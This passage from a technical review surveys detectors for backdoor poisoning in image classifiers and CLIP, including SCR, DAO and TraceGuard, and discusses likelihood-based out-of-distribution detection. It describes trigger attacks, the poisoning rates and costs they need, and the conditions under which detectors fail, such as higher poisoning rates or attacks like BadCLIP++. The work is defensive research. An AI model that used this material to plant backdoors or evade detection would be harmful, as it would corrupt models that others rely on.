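Results were mixed in two further tests, each with 40% of the target class poisoned. On larger photographs from 12 ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was 49% with no defence, 38% with gradients alone and 19% with COLLIDER. Against WaNet, which warps images slightly instead of adding a patch, gradients alone reduced the success rate from 92% to 5.7%, and adding LID reduced it only a little further, to 4.3%.

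Dolatabadi and colleagues tried to recover some accuracy by using the rejected images without their labels. This raised accuracy in the BadNets test to 84.7% and slightly reduced the attack success rate. But in the test with stripes, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 31.2%. The unlabelled images still contained the stripes, so the network could learn to associate them with the target class.

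### Distance from clean images

Another way to find poisoned images is to estimate where clean images lie and look for images that lie elsewhere. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the clean images of each class as lying, at every layer of the network, on a surface surrounded by a thin tube. An image containing the backdoor trigger should fall outside the tube at some layers, even if it ends up among images of the target class.

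An earlier method, TED, sorts clean images at each layer by their distance from the input and records the rank of the first one that belongs to the class the model predicts. A normal input should have a low rank throughout, while a triggered one starts near its true class and moves towards the target class. But an input far from all the clean images still gets the best possible rank if the nearest one belongs to the target class.

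TED++ fixes this by setting a maximum distance, based on how far apart nearby clean images of the same class are. An input farther than this from every clean image of its predicted class gets the worst possible rank, which is 50 when there are five clean images in each of ten classes. TED++ then lists each input's ranks from all layers, uses PCA to learn what these lists look like for clean images, and flags inputs whose lists do not fit the pattern. The tube is therefore a distance limit around a few clean images, and the method never fits a curved surface.

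On CIFAR-10, TED++ had an average AUC of 96.7% against nine attacks with five clean images per class, compared with 83.0% for TED, though TED did better against two of the attacks. With two clean images per class, the averages were 94.6% for TED++ and 69.2% for TED. When 40% of the classes had no clean images, TED++'s average fell to 88.0%.

TED++ screens inputs to a trained model, and Le and colleagues did not test it on training images. One could run the same calculation on a training set, but the network has already fitted those images, so even clean ones may have different ranks from new inputs. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that tubes could help clean a training set.

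### Rebuilding each image from clean ones

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training images and combines it with the search for a shared shift used in spectral signatures. Clean images of the same class can look very different, which can hide the effect of a trigger, so the method is designed to subtract this variation first.

It trains a network on the poisoned data and computes a representation h for each training image. It then rebuilds h as a weighted average of the representations h₁, h₂, …, of clean reference images from the same class. The weights α₁, α₂, …, are the ones that minimise

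‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²

where each weight is at least 0 and the weights add up to 1. The second term discourages SCR from relying on just a few references. The part that the references can't explain is the residual

r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

A large residual is weak evidence of poisoning, because a clean image may simply be unlike any of the references. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share. For each class, it fits a mixture of two round clouds with the same spread:

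p(r) = (1 − π)·N(0, I) + π·N(u, I)

The first cloud is centred at zero and represents clean images. The second, which contains a share π of the class, is centred at the shift u. Any class may contain some chance pattern that looks like a shift, so SCR compares classes. It divides the length of u by the square root of the number of coordinates to get a strength U for each class, and then calculates

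Z = (U − median of U) / (median distance of U from its median)

SCR then scores images only in classes with Z above 10. Each image's score is how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift, s = r·u/‖u‖. To set the threshold, SCR rebuilds each clean reference from the others and calculates the same score. With 30 references per class and the default settings, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average of these reference scores.

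The direction matters because representations have many coordinates. Suppose residuals have 1,000 coordinates, each varying randomly with standard deviation 1, and a trigger shifts each residual by 5 in one direction. The typical length of a residual rises only from 31.6 to 32.0, a smaller change than the normal variation in length. But along the direction of the shift, poisoned images are on average five standard deviations from the clean average.

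Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks, including some designed to make poisoned images blend in with clean ones. They used all twelve on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other two data sets, including Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images detected | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean images flagged | 1.96% | 0.43% | 0.23% |
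| Poisoned images detected by the best of eight other methods | 86.0% | 68.8% | 87.0% |
| Attack success rate after deletion and retraining | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

SCR detected at least 98.2% of the poisoned images in every test, and it flagged nothing when the training data contained none. SPECTRE was the best of the other methods on CIFAR-10, although Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. On the other two data sets, it detected only about 66% of the poisoned images. None of the eight other methods used LID, so it is unclear how SCR would compare with COLLIDER on the same attacks.

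SCR's false positive rates are low overall, but it removes a large share of the clean images in the target class. If SCR filters only that class, as intended, all the false positives come from it. The target class makes up about 1% of CIFAR-100, so flagging 0.43% of all clean images deletes roughly 40% of the clean images in that class. The share is nearly half for Tiny ImageNet and about a fifth for CIFAR-10.

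Another test supports this calculation. When Yang and colleagues removed the comparison between classes and filtered every class, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images. They suggest that SCR adapts the shift to chance patterns in the training images, so these images score higher than the references.

These losses had a modest effect on accuracy. After retraining, overall accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of a network trained on clean data, but accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after deleting only the poisoned images. Deleting the same number of images from each class at random left the attack success rate at 60% or more, so SCR's choice of images matters.

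Other versions of SCR show which steps are important. The table gives the share of poisoned images detected.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Subtract the average of all references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Subtract the single nearest reference | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
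| Score by the length of the residual | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

Rebuilding each image separately helped most on Tiny ImageNet, and using only the nearest reference instead worked poorly on every data set. Scoring by length instead of direction also missed most of the poisoned images on the two data sets with more classes. The type of network made little difference, and average detection across four types was at least 98.9% on each data set.

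The comparison between classes assumes that the attacker has only one target class. If an attacker targeted most classes, the median shift would rise and there might be no class that stood out. Yang and colleagues left attacks with several targets to future work. They also focused on attacks with a success rate above 80%, so the results are less informative about weak backdoors, which may leave a smaller shift in the network's representations.

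### What the user has to supply

| Method | Screens | Clean images needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training set | None | Upper limit on the number of poisons; two training runs |
| SPECTRE | Training set | None | Poisoned share; two training runs |
| COLLIDER | Training set | None for selecting images | Share of the data to keep; one training run |
| SCR | Training set | About 30 per class | A single target class; two training runs |
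| Jin and colleagues' LID detector | Inputs | A large sample | A finished model |
| TED++ | Inputs | At least 2 per class | A finished model |

The methods that need no clean images still require the user to decide how much to delete. If the user sets the limit for spectral signatures too low, some poisons will remain, and a few may be enough to plant a backdoor. COLLIDER discards most of the data, so the user doesn't have to estimate the poisoning rate. But when testing it, Dolatabadi and colleagues held out a set of clean images, 4% of the data on CIFAR-10, to choose between versions of the model.

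SCR needs a clean reference set instead of the poisoning rate, and the set grows with the number of classes. At thirty images per class, it contains 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The last two are each about 6% of the size of the training set. SCR did worse with much smaller reference sets, which cover less of the variety within a class and make the threshold less reliable.

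The references also have to be clean. If one of them contained the trigger, SCR could use it to rebuild poisoned images more accurately, which would shrink the residuals it relies on. Picking references from the suspect data by eye is risky because, as Han and colleagues found, annotators miss most clean-label poisons. Taking new photographs or using an older, trusted collection would be safer, but those images must resemble the training data. Otherwise, ordinary differences between the two sources could look like a shared shift.

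A fixed number of references per class is also impractical for images with free-form captions, which don't belong to a fixed set of classes. For these images, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) instead compares each example with its neighbours, using LID and density ratio scores.

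## Can geometry clean web-scale image-text data?

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from images paired with whatever captions came with them on the web. These pairs have no class labels, so a detector can't search for a shared shift within "dogs" or "trucks", but it can still measure how isolated each image is.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that produce representations in the same space. Training handles one batch of pairs at a time. For each image, it minimises

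−ln( exp(sim(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) )

where xᵢ is the image's representation, tᵢ is its caption's, sim measures similarity, and τ is a number that the model learns. The sum covers every caption in the batch, so the loss falls as the image moves closer to its own caption than to the others. A matching term does the same for each caption. The trained model can then label a new photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest.

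In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Hanxun Huang and colleagues note that poisoning just 0.01% of the training pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP, while attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data. They cite an estimated cost of about $10 to poison 0.01% of a web-scale data set and $10,000 to poison 0.1%.

### Scores that compare a point with its neighbours

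The simplest measure of isolation is the k-distance, the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large k-distance means sparse surroundings, but some clean regions are naturally sparse. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing a point q with each of its k nearest neighbours o:

SLOF(q) = mean over o of [ k-distance(q) / k-distance(o) ]

An ordinary point scores about 1. A score of 2 means the ball around q must be roughly twice as wide as the balls around its neighbours to contain k points. The older local outlier factor (LOF) uses a smoother estimate of density, which requires an extra round of neighbour searches.

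SLOF compares radii, but density depends on volume, which grows as the radius raised to the power of the dimension. Suppose the ball around q is 1.25 times as wide as the ball around its neighbour and contains the same number of points. On a two-dimensional sheet, q's surroundings are 1.25², or 1.56, times as sparse. In 20 dimensions they are about 87 times as sparse. SLOF gives 1.25 in both cases. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimension (LID):

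DAO(q) = mean over o of [ k-distance(q) / k-distance(o) ]^LID(o)

SLOF is therefore DAO with every LID set to 1.

Anderberg and colleagues derive DAO from a ratio of densities. Let F_q(r) be the probability that a new example falls within distance r of q, and F_o(r) the same probability for a nearby point o. Balls of equal radius have equal volume, so the density around o divided by the density around q is F_o(r)/F_q(r). They average this ratio over random points o in a small ball around q and let the radii shrink to zero. The limit is 1 if q's surroundings are as dense as its neighbours' and greater than 1 if they are sparser.

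To estimate the ratio from n data points, set r to k-distance(q). The ball around q then holds k of the n points, so F_q(r) is about k/n. The ball around o with radius k-distance(o) also holds k points, so F_o(k-distance(o)) is about k/n too and can replace F_q(r) in the denominator:

F_o(k-distance(q)) / F_o(k-distance(o)) ≈ [ k-distance(q) / k-distance(o) ]^LID(o)

Both probabilities on the left now describe balls around o, so the power law underlying LID turns their ratio into a ratio of distances. The exponent is therefore the neighbour's LID, not q's. In the proof, Anderberg and colleagues first let the radius for measuring density shrink to zero, then shrink the ball from which they draw the neighbours.

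The exponent also magnifies errors in LID. With a distance ratio of 1.25 and a true LID of 20, the correct value is 87, but an LID estimate of 15 gives 28 and one of 25 gives 265. Errors of this size are typical with 16 neighbours, according to Levina and Bickel's approximation.

### When the correction for dimension helps

Anderberg and colleagues compared DAO with SLOF, LOF and k-distance on 873 data sets. Each of the 480 synthetic sets had two clusters of 800 points in a 32-dimensional space, one with 8 dimensions and the other with anywhere from 2 to 32. They labelled roughly the outermost 5% of each cluster as outliers.

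When both clusters had 8 dimensions, the four methods did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO stayed as accurate while the others got worse. K-distance lost the most accuracy, and its AUC fell almost one percentage point further behind DAO's for each extra dimension of difference. Distances are larger in the higher-dimensional cluster, so k-distance tends to flag that cluster's ordinary points.

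DAO also had the best average rank on 393 real data sets. Its lead over SLOF tended to be larger in data sets where LID varied widely, and in those where neighbouring points had different LIDs, but both correlations were weak (0.34 and −0.17, respectively).

DAO's performance also depended on the LID estimator. The maximum likelihood estimate worked well, but with LIDL, which trains generative models, DAO sometimes did worse than SLOF and LOF. Anderberg and colleagues suspect that a neural network learns mostly from the majority of points and so models the regions around outliers poorly.

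These tests favour DAO in ways that a search for poisoned data may not. For every method, Anderberg and colleagues reported the number of neighbours that gave the highest AUC. Nobody can pick that number without already knowing which records are outliers. They also removed duplicate records from the real data, but poisoned examples often closely resemble one another.

### Detecting backdoors in CLIP

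Huang and colleagues tested all these scores except LOF on CC3M, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web. Some links had expired, which left them with 2.3 million pairs. In their threat model, the attacker can alter training pairs but cannot interfere with training. The defender controls training but does not know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate or which pairs are poisoned.

The experiments covered ten attacks, all but one with "banana" as the only target. Most add a trigger to an image and replace its caption with a phrase such as "a photo of a banana". The triggers include a small black-and-white patch, a photo filter, a slight warp, a faint Hello Kitty picture and stripes. A clean-label attack adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas. Another attack has no trigger and pairs one chosen image with many different banana captions, so that the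 model misclassifies that image.

The defender first trains CLIP on the untrusted data. The detector then draws random batches of 2,048 pairs and finds each image's 16 nearest neighbours among the other images and the captions in its batch. Training the model takes about 100 processor-hours, and scoring the whole data set then takes about 15 minutes on four A100 processors.

The table shows AUCs for two image networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16. The poisoning rate was 0.01% for the repeated image and for the patch with ResNet-50, 0.07% for the clean-label attack, and 0.1% for the rest.

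| Attack | ResNet-50: LID | k-distance | DAO | ViT-B-16: LID | k-distance | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 45.4% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Clean-label patch | 88.2% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 70.3% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| Photo filter | 61.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 25.5% | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Warp | 57.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Faint picture | 54.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
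| Stripes | 54.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 17.6% | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| Optimised trigger | 43.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 88.8% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Three triggers, one target | 94.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 97.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 86.8% |
| One repeated image | 80.6% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 79.0% | 95.7% | 98.2% |

With ResNet-50, k-distance and DAO were excellent at detecting every attack. Cognitive Distillation, a backdoor detector designed for ordinary classifiers, did almost as well on most attacks, but it scored only 48.7% on the clean-label attack and took 11 hours.

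LID alone was unreliable. It matched the other scores on the ResNet-50 patch attack but was close to chance on five other attacks. With ViT-B-16, it often ranked poisoned examples as less anomalous than clean ones, and its AUC against the faint picture was only 12.9%.

All three scores in the table were lower with ViT-B-16 than with ResNet-50 on every attack, except for LID on the optimised trigger. To get around this, Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training any network on what remains.

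### What dimension added

Comparing DAO with SLOF isolates the effect of the LID exponent. On ResNet-50, their AUCs never differed by more than 0.04 percentage points. They stayed within 0.2 points in 18 further tests on two larger collections, CC12M and RedCaps. With ViT-B-16, DAO did worse than SLOF against eight of the ten attacks. Averaged over all ten attacks, k-distance scored 92.5%, SLOF 92.4% and DAO 91.5%.

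The correction for dimension made almost no difference with one network and slightly worsened results with the other. With ResNet-50, SLOF was already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement. In synthetic tests by Anderberg and colleagues, DAO had no advantage when all regions had the same dimension, which suggests another reason. If LID varies little across CLIP's representations, the exponent mostly adds noise from estimating LID with 16 neighbours.

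Even comparing densities did not always help. Against the faint picture with ViT-B-16, k-distance had an AUC of 99.7%, compared with 88.4% for SLOF and 84.5% for DAO. The poisoned images' nearest neighbours were probably isolated too, which would bring the ratio closer to 1 even though the distances were large. With three triggers and several targets, the order reversed, and DAO beat k-distance by 8.5 points. Someone who doesn't know the attack has no clear reason to prefer either score, but k-distance needs no LID estimate and did about as well overall.

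### How the poisoning rate changes the neighbourhood

The attacks in the table differ in poisoning rate as well as trigger, because Huang and colleagues used roughly the lowest rate at which each attack worked. The trigger alone may therefore not explain why LID works on some attacks and fails on others. In a separate test with ResNet-50, the team kept the patch trigger and changed only the rate.

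| Poisoning rate | Average poisoned images per batch | LID | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 0.01% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 205 | 1.2% | 95.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

LID separates poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but at 1% it ranks almost all the poisoned images as less anomalous than the clean ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that poisoned images have high LIDs at low rates and low LIDs at high rates. A likely cause, which they don't mention, is the make-up of the batches, because a poisoned image looks isolated only if the other poisoned images close to it are missing from its batch. If an isolated image has an estimated LID of 50, moving one of its 16 neighbours to a tenth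 of the farthest neighbour's distance would lower the estimate to about 6.

The attack that repeats one image provides a check on this explanation. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 18% of the copies share a batch with another copy, so they have a neighbour at a distance of almost zero and should have the lowest LIDs. Even if every other copy ranked above all the clean images, the AUC would be about 82%. Huang and colleagues tested this attack four times, with two networks on CC3M and with ResNet-50 on CC12M and RedCaps, and LID's AUC was between 79.0% and 81.8%.

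Other results show that one companion is not always enough to reverse the signal. At a rate of 0.01%, about 18% of the images with a patch also share a batch with another such image, yet LID's AUC was 99.3%. These are different photographs with the same patch, so their representations are probably not close enough.

The attacks with three triggers are another partial exception. LID's AUC on them was 94.9% and 97.1% with ResNet-50, despite a poisoning rate of 0.1%. If the triggers were equally common, about half of the poisoned images had no companion with the same trigger, which may explain some of the difference. The results also depend on the network. With ViT-B-16, LID's AUC for single-trigger attacks at the same rate ranged from 12.9% to 88.8%.

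K-distance and the density ratios kept working at much higher poisoning rates than this explanation alone would predict. At a rate of 5%, a batch holds about 100 poisoned images, so all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image could be poisoned too. K-distance still separated poisoned from clean images perfectly, which suggests that poisoned images are farther from one another than clean images are from their neighbours. SLOF's AUC of 99.9% is harder to explain, because in a single tight cluster each poisoned image would have about the same local density as its poisoned neighbours and score about 1. SLOF failed at 10%, but using 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored its AUC to 99.99%.

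Small batches are an important reason the method works. A batch of 2,048 contains about one in every 1,100 pairs, so the 16th-nearest neighbour in a batch corresponds very roughly to the 18,000th-nearest in the full collection. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only about 2,300 pairs are poisoned, too few to fill such a wide neighbourhood. A search for 16 neighbours in the full collection would compare poisoned images mainly with one another.

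The detector assumes that a random batch has the same poisoning rate as the full data set, according to Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, a copy of the notes to the released code. If a user checked a folder of suspicious images together, most of each image's neighbours could be poisoned. The notes suggest comparing images against a small clean set when the assumption fails.

Huang and colleagues also tried an attack that penalises high SLOF scores for poisoned images during training, but the detectors' AUCs rose to 100%. They argue that an attacker can't make an image look ordinary in every possible random batch. The attacker controlled the training process in this test, which is more power than their threat model allows, but the test covered only one trigger and one form of penalty.

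### How many clean pairs each poison costs

At a rate of 0.01%, about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs are poisoned. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% removes 230,000 pairs, so even if this catches every poisoned pair, it also deletes about a thousand clean pairs for each one.

A more careful threshold would wrongly remove fewer clean pairs. Huang and colleagues report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned images. Applied to 2.3 million pairs, that rate gives the following approximate numbers.

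| Network, attack and score | Poisoned pairs caught | Clean pairs deleted | Clean pairs per poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photo filter, DAO | 2,185 of 2,300 | 6,200 | 3 |
| ResNet-50, patch, DAO | 218 of 230 | 6,400 | 30 |
| ViT-B-16, patch, k-distance | 2,185 of 2,300 | 143,000 | 66 |
| ResNet-50, clean-label patch, DAO | 1,530 of 1,610 | 263,000 | 172 |
| ViT-B-16, patch, DAO | 2,185 of 2,300 | 697,000 | 319 |

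DAO deletes almost the same number of clean pairs in the first two rows, but the second attack has a tenth as many poisons, so DAO deletes about ten times as many clean pairs for each poison it catches. In the last row, DAO has an AUC of 95.3%, yet it would have to delete about 30% of the clean data to catch 95% of the poisons.

A real defender can't set the threshold this way because it requires knowing which images are poisoned. Huang and colleagues therefore used DAO with ResNet-50 to delete a fixed 10% of the data, then trained a new model on the rest.

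| Attack | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Warp | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Faint picture | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Stripes | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One repeated image | 100% | 0% |

Deleting 1% was enough to stop the patch attack. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, stayed between about 16% and 17%. Such low accuracy is normal for CLIP models trained on so little data, but it makes the test less sensitive to lost information. There were some signs of damage when Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the new model's representations. In the two tests with three triggers, the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about six percentage points lower than with the poisoned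 model. In the other tests it changed by less than two points.

They also added a training objective that compares images with one another. The attack success rate was then at most 0.3% in all nine tests, and accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher than before cleaning. Part of this gain comes from the new objective, which improves CLIP even without filtering.

The repeated-image attack still succeeded 100% of the time against RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two methods that train directly on the poisoned data. Deleting the copies is a more direct solution, because the attack depends on one image appearing many times with false captions.

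### A backdoor that nobody planted

Some of the "clean" pairs with high scores were not worth keeping. Huang and colleagues ranked the original CC3M images by DAO, without adding any poisons, and found that many at the top of the list were placeholders with messages such as "this image is no longer available". Websites had replaced the original pictures with these placeholders, so the captions no longer matched the images. Deleting such pairs may explain why the model lost so little accuracy.

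Huang and colleagues also noticed 798 similar images that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These images made up about 0.03% of the data, more than the 0.01% that is enough for a deliberate patch attack. The researchers suspected that CLIP had learned an accidental backdoor from them.

To test this, Huang, Erfani and colleagues, in *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, started from one of the cake pictures and adjusted a pattern until adding it to other images moved those images' representations towards the cake caption. They then added this caption to ImageNet as an extra class and put the pattern on all the test images. The model they had trained on CC3M assigned 92% of the images to the cake class, and a public model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on the larger CC12M dataset, assigned about 99%.

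A pattern that can be optimised this freely might fool a model even without a backdoor. To check this, Huang and colleagues repeated the search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the success rates were only 45% and 13%. However, those searches started from random pixels rather than a picture of the target, which weakens the comparison. Some of the cake pattern's success could also be ordinary recognition, since a model should match part of a birthday cake to a caption about one. Still, it is a problem if a small group of repeated web images can make a model ignore everything else in a photograph.

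The cake images again show the effect of random batches. A batch of 2,048 contains only about 0.7 of them on average, so each one often appears without any of its near-copies and looks isolated. Searching the whole collection for duplicates would find them more directly, without training CLIP first.

### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons by other researchers have not settled how well DAO works. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on CC3M with nine attacks and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They report an average AUC of 92.9% for DAO and 98.7% for their own method, CASCADE, which first looks for captions that don't match their images, then for other captions similar to the most suspicious ones.

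However, their figures for DAO are weak evidence. Four of the nine AUCs are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published for ViT-B-16, although Chen and colleagues say they used ResNet-50. For the patch attack, they report that DAO can catch every poisoned pair with a false positive rate of 2.06%, which implies an AUC of at least 97.9%, but they give an AUC of 95.3%.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for the detector by Huang and colleagues. In those tests, the detector caught 4.8% of the patch poisons while flagging 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than deleting pairs at random. Over 19 attacks, it caught 7.4% of the poisons on average. Measuring how well each image matched its caption caught 97.4% of the patch poisons, at a similar false positive rate.

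The source of the representations may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues take them from a model that has already learned the backdoor, so the poisoned images occupy their own region. Li and colleagues assume that the defender has to filter the data before training and can use only public encoders. If they ran the detector under the same restriction, the encoder had not learned the backdoor and would represent an image with a small patch much like any other image. Activation clustering failed in a similar way when Dey and Islam replaced the poisoned model's representations with DINOv2's.

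TraceGuard, the method that Li and colleagues propose, also relies on neighbours but compares images and captions. For each pair, one of its scores is

mean over j of sim(tᵢ, tⱼ)

where j runs over the ten pairs whose images are most similar to image i, and tᵢ and tⱼ are the captions' representations. A low value means that similar images have different captions. A dog with a banana caption would score low because its neighbours are dogs with captions about dogs. TraceGuard combines this with the reverse comparison, other measures of mismatch and a search for unusually common phrases. It caught 98.4% of the poisons on average and deleted 5.4% of the clean pairs, without knowing the poisoning rate.

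TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack success rate after retraining was still 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without filtering. It also deleted 5% to 10% of the data in collections that contained no poisons, and 20% of a clean collection that mixed several sources. Against another attack, BadCLIP++, it missed the poisons at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. That is a serious limitation for web data, where poisoning even 0.1% of a large collection would be expensive for an attacker.

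## Can generative models flag unfamiliar or copied examples by their dimension?

The CLIP detectors find suspicious images by comparing them with their neighbours. A generative model learns where its training data lie, so it can score an image without a neighbour search. Many generative models can calculate an image's likelihood, which is the probability density the model gives to that image. With photographs, a detector that flags low-likelihood images as unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, can be worse than guessing.

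### The likelihood paradox

A normalising flow is a network that turns random noise into images through reversible steps, which lets it calculate the probability density, or likelihood, of any image. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers from SVHN higher likelihoods than new CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it doesn't generate house numbers. Using its likelihood to detect SVHN images gives an AUC of 6.3%, which means that when a house number is paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number gets the higher likelihood about 94% of the time. A diffusion model, which doesn't generate house numbers either, does about as badly, with an AUC of 6.4%.

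*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of generating an image from a region is roughly the region's density times its volume, so a region with very high density can have almost no probability if it is thin enough.

Suppose a model of three-dimensional data puts 99.9% of its probability on a thin sheet and 0.1% on a distant wire. The sheet has a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The wire has a spread of 1 along its length and 0.0001 in the other two directions. Density is proportional to the share of probability divided by the product of the three spreads, which gives about 10,000 for the sheet and 100,000 for the wire. Points on the wire therefore have about ten times the likelihood of points on the sheet, but only about one in a thousand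 of the model's samples lands there.

In this example, with a large spread σ and a small spread ε, the volume is proportional to

ε³ × (σ/ε)^LID

Each dimension that a region lacks divides its volume by σ/ε. Images can differ by many dimensions, and even if σ/ε is only 10, a region with 20 fewer dimensions has 10²⁰ times less volume.

This also explains why the paradox occurs only with simpler images, which can have a high density and almost no probability. If the unfamiliar images had more dimensions than the training images, a high density around them would come with a large volume and therefore a high probability. The model would then generate such images, but it doesn't.

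The argument shows that the paradox is possible, but not why a model would assign high density to images it was not trained on. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that flows rely heavily on local patterns, such as the similarity of adjacent pixels. Images of house numbers share these patterns with the training images.

Poor training is another possible explanation, so Kamkari and colleagues also tested images that the models had generated. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, gave nearly all of its own images lower likelihoods than it gave handwritten digits. The generated images come from the model's own distribution, so a mismatch between the model and the real clothing pictures can't be the reason.

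### Reading likelihood together with dimension

The proposed detector accepts an image as familiar only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension (LID) both exceed their thresholds. The model puts little probability around an image with a low likelihood, because the density there is low, and also around one with a high likelihood but a low LID, because it lies in a thin region.

The LID has to come from the model, because a model that never generates house numbers can't supply neighbours for one. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues count the independent changes to the noise that noticeably change the image. For a diffusion model, they collect many score vectors near the image. These vectors point back towards the surface, so the number of dimensions they span is the number of perpendicular directions, and subtracting it from the total gives the LID. (FLIPD, the faster formula from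 the same group, came later.)

Both methods need a cutoff for what counts as a noticeable change. The researchers set it so that the average LID of the training images matched an estimate from local PCA. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the flow's AUC from about 73% with a fixed cutoff to 93.6%.

The table gives the flow's AUCs. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but from other classes.

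| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | LID | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 7.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Digits | Clothing | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.3% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 1.4% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | – | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | – | 56.2% |

In the first four rows, one score works and the other is almost entirely wrong. Low LID identifies unfamiliar images when they are simpler than the familiar ones, but fails completely when they are more complex.

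The combined AUC in these rows equals the better of the two single scores, partly because of how Kamkari and colleagues calculate it. For each false positive rate, they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most unfamiliar images. They can always set one threshold so low that it has no effect, so the combination can hardly do worse than either score alone. A real user doesn't know whether to expect simple or complex images and has to fix both thresholds in advance, which would probably give worse results.

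The method is weak on the last two rows, which are closer to what someone cleaning a photograph collection would face. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have similar complexity, so dimension does little to separate them. The faces can be detected more reliably than with this method, which scored 65.5%, since the normalised autoencoder, a model designed for this task, reached 88.7%.

Much of the signal may also be ordinary visual complexity. Kamkari and colleagues tested an alternative that corrects the flow's likelihood using the image's compressed size. It had an AUC of 83.5% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers without estimating dimension. But in the reverse direction it did worse than the plain likelihood, at 77.1% compared with 98.7%, because it applies the same correction whether or not the likelihood is misleading.

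### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Many training sets are tables, such as medical records or card transactions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on 47 tables. They trained it on half of the normal records, then scored the other half together with the anomalies. The flow's likelihood averaged an AUC of 85.8%, the highest of 14 methods. The local outlier factor, which compares densities, averaged 81.7%.

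By their definition, the paradox occurs only if most of the other methods beat the flow and all of those that do beat it by a large margin. They found no such case. The definition is lenient, because a single method that barely beats the flow is enough to rule the paradox out. However, a simpler count gives a similar result. The flow's AUC was below 50% on only one table, a collection of yeast proteins, where the same was true of eight of the other 13 methods.

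Kim and colleagues give two reasons, and the first is that tables have fewer features than images have pixels. For an accurate model, the average log likelihood of normal data minus that of anomalies is

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

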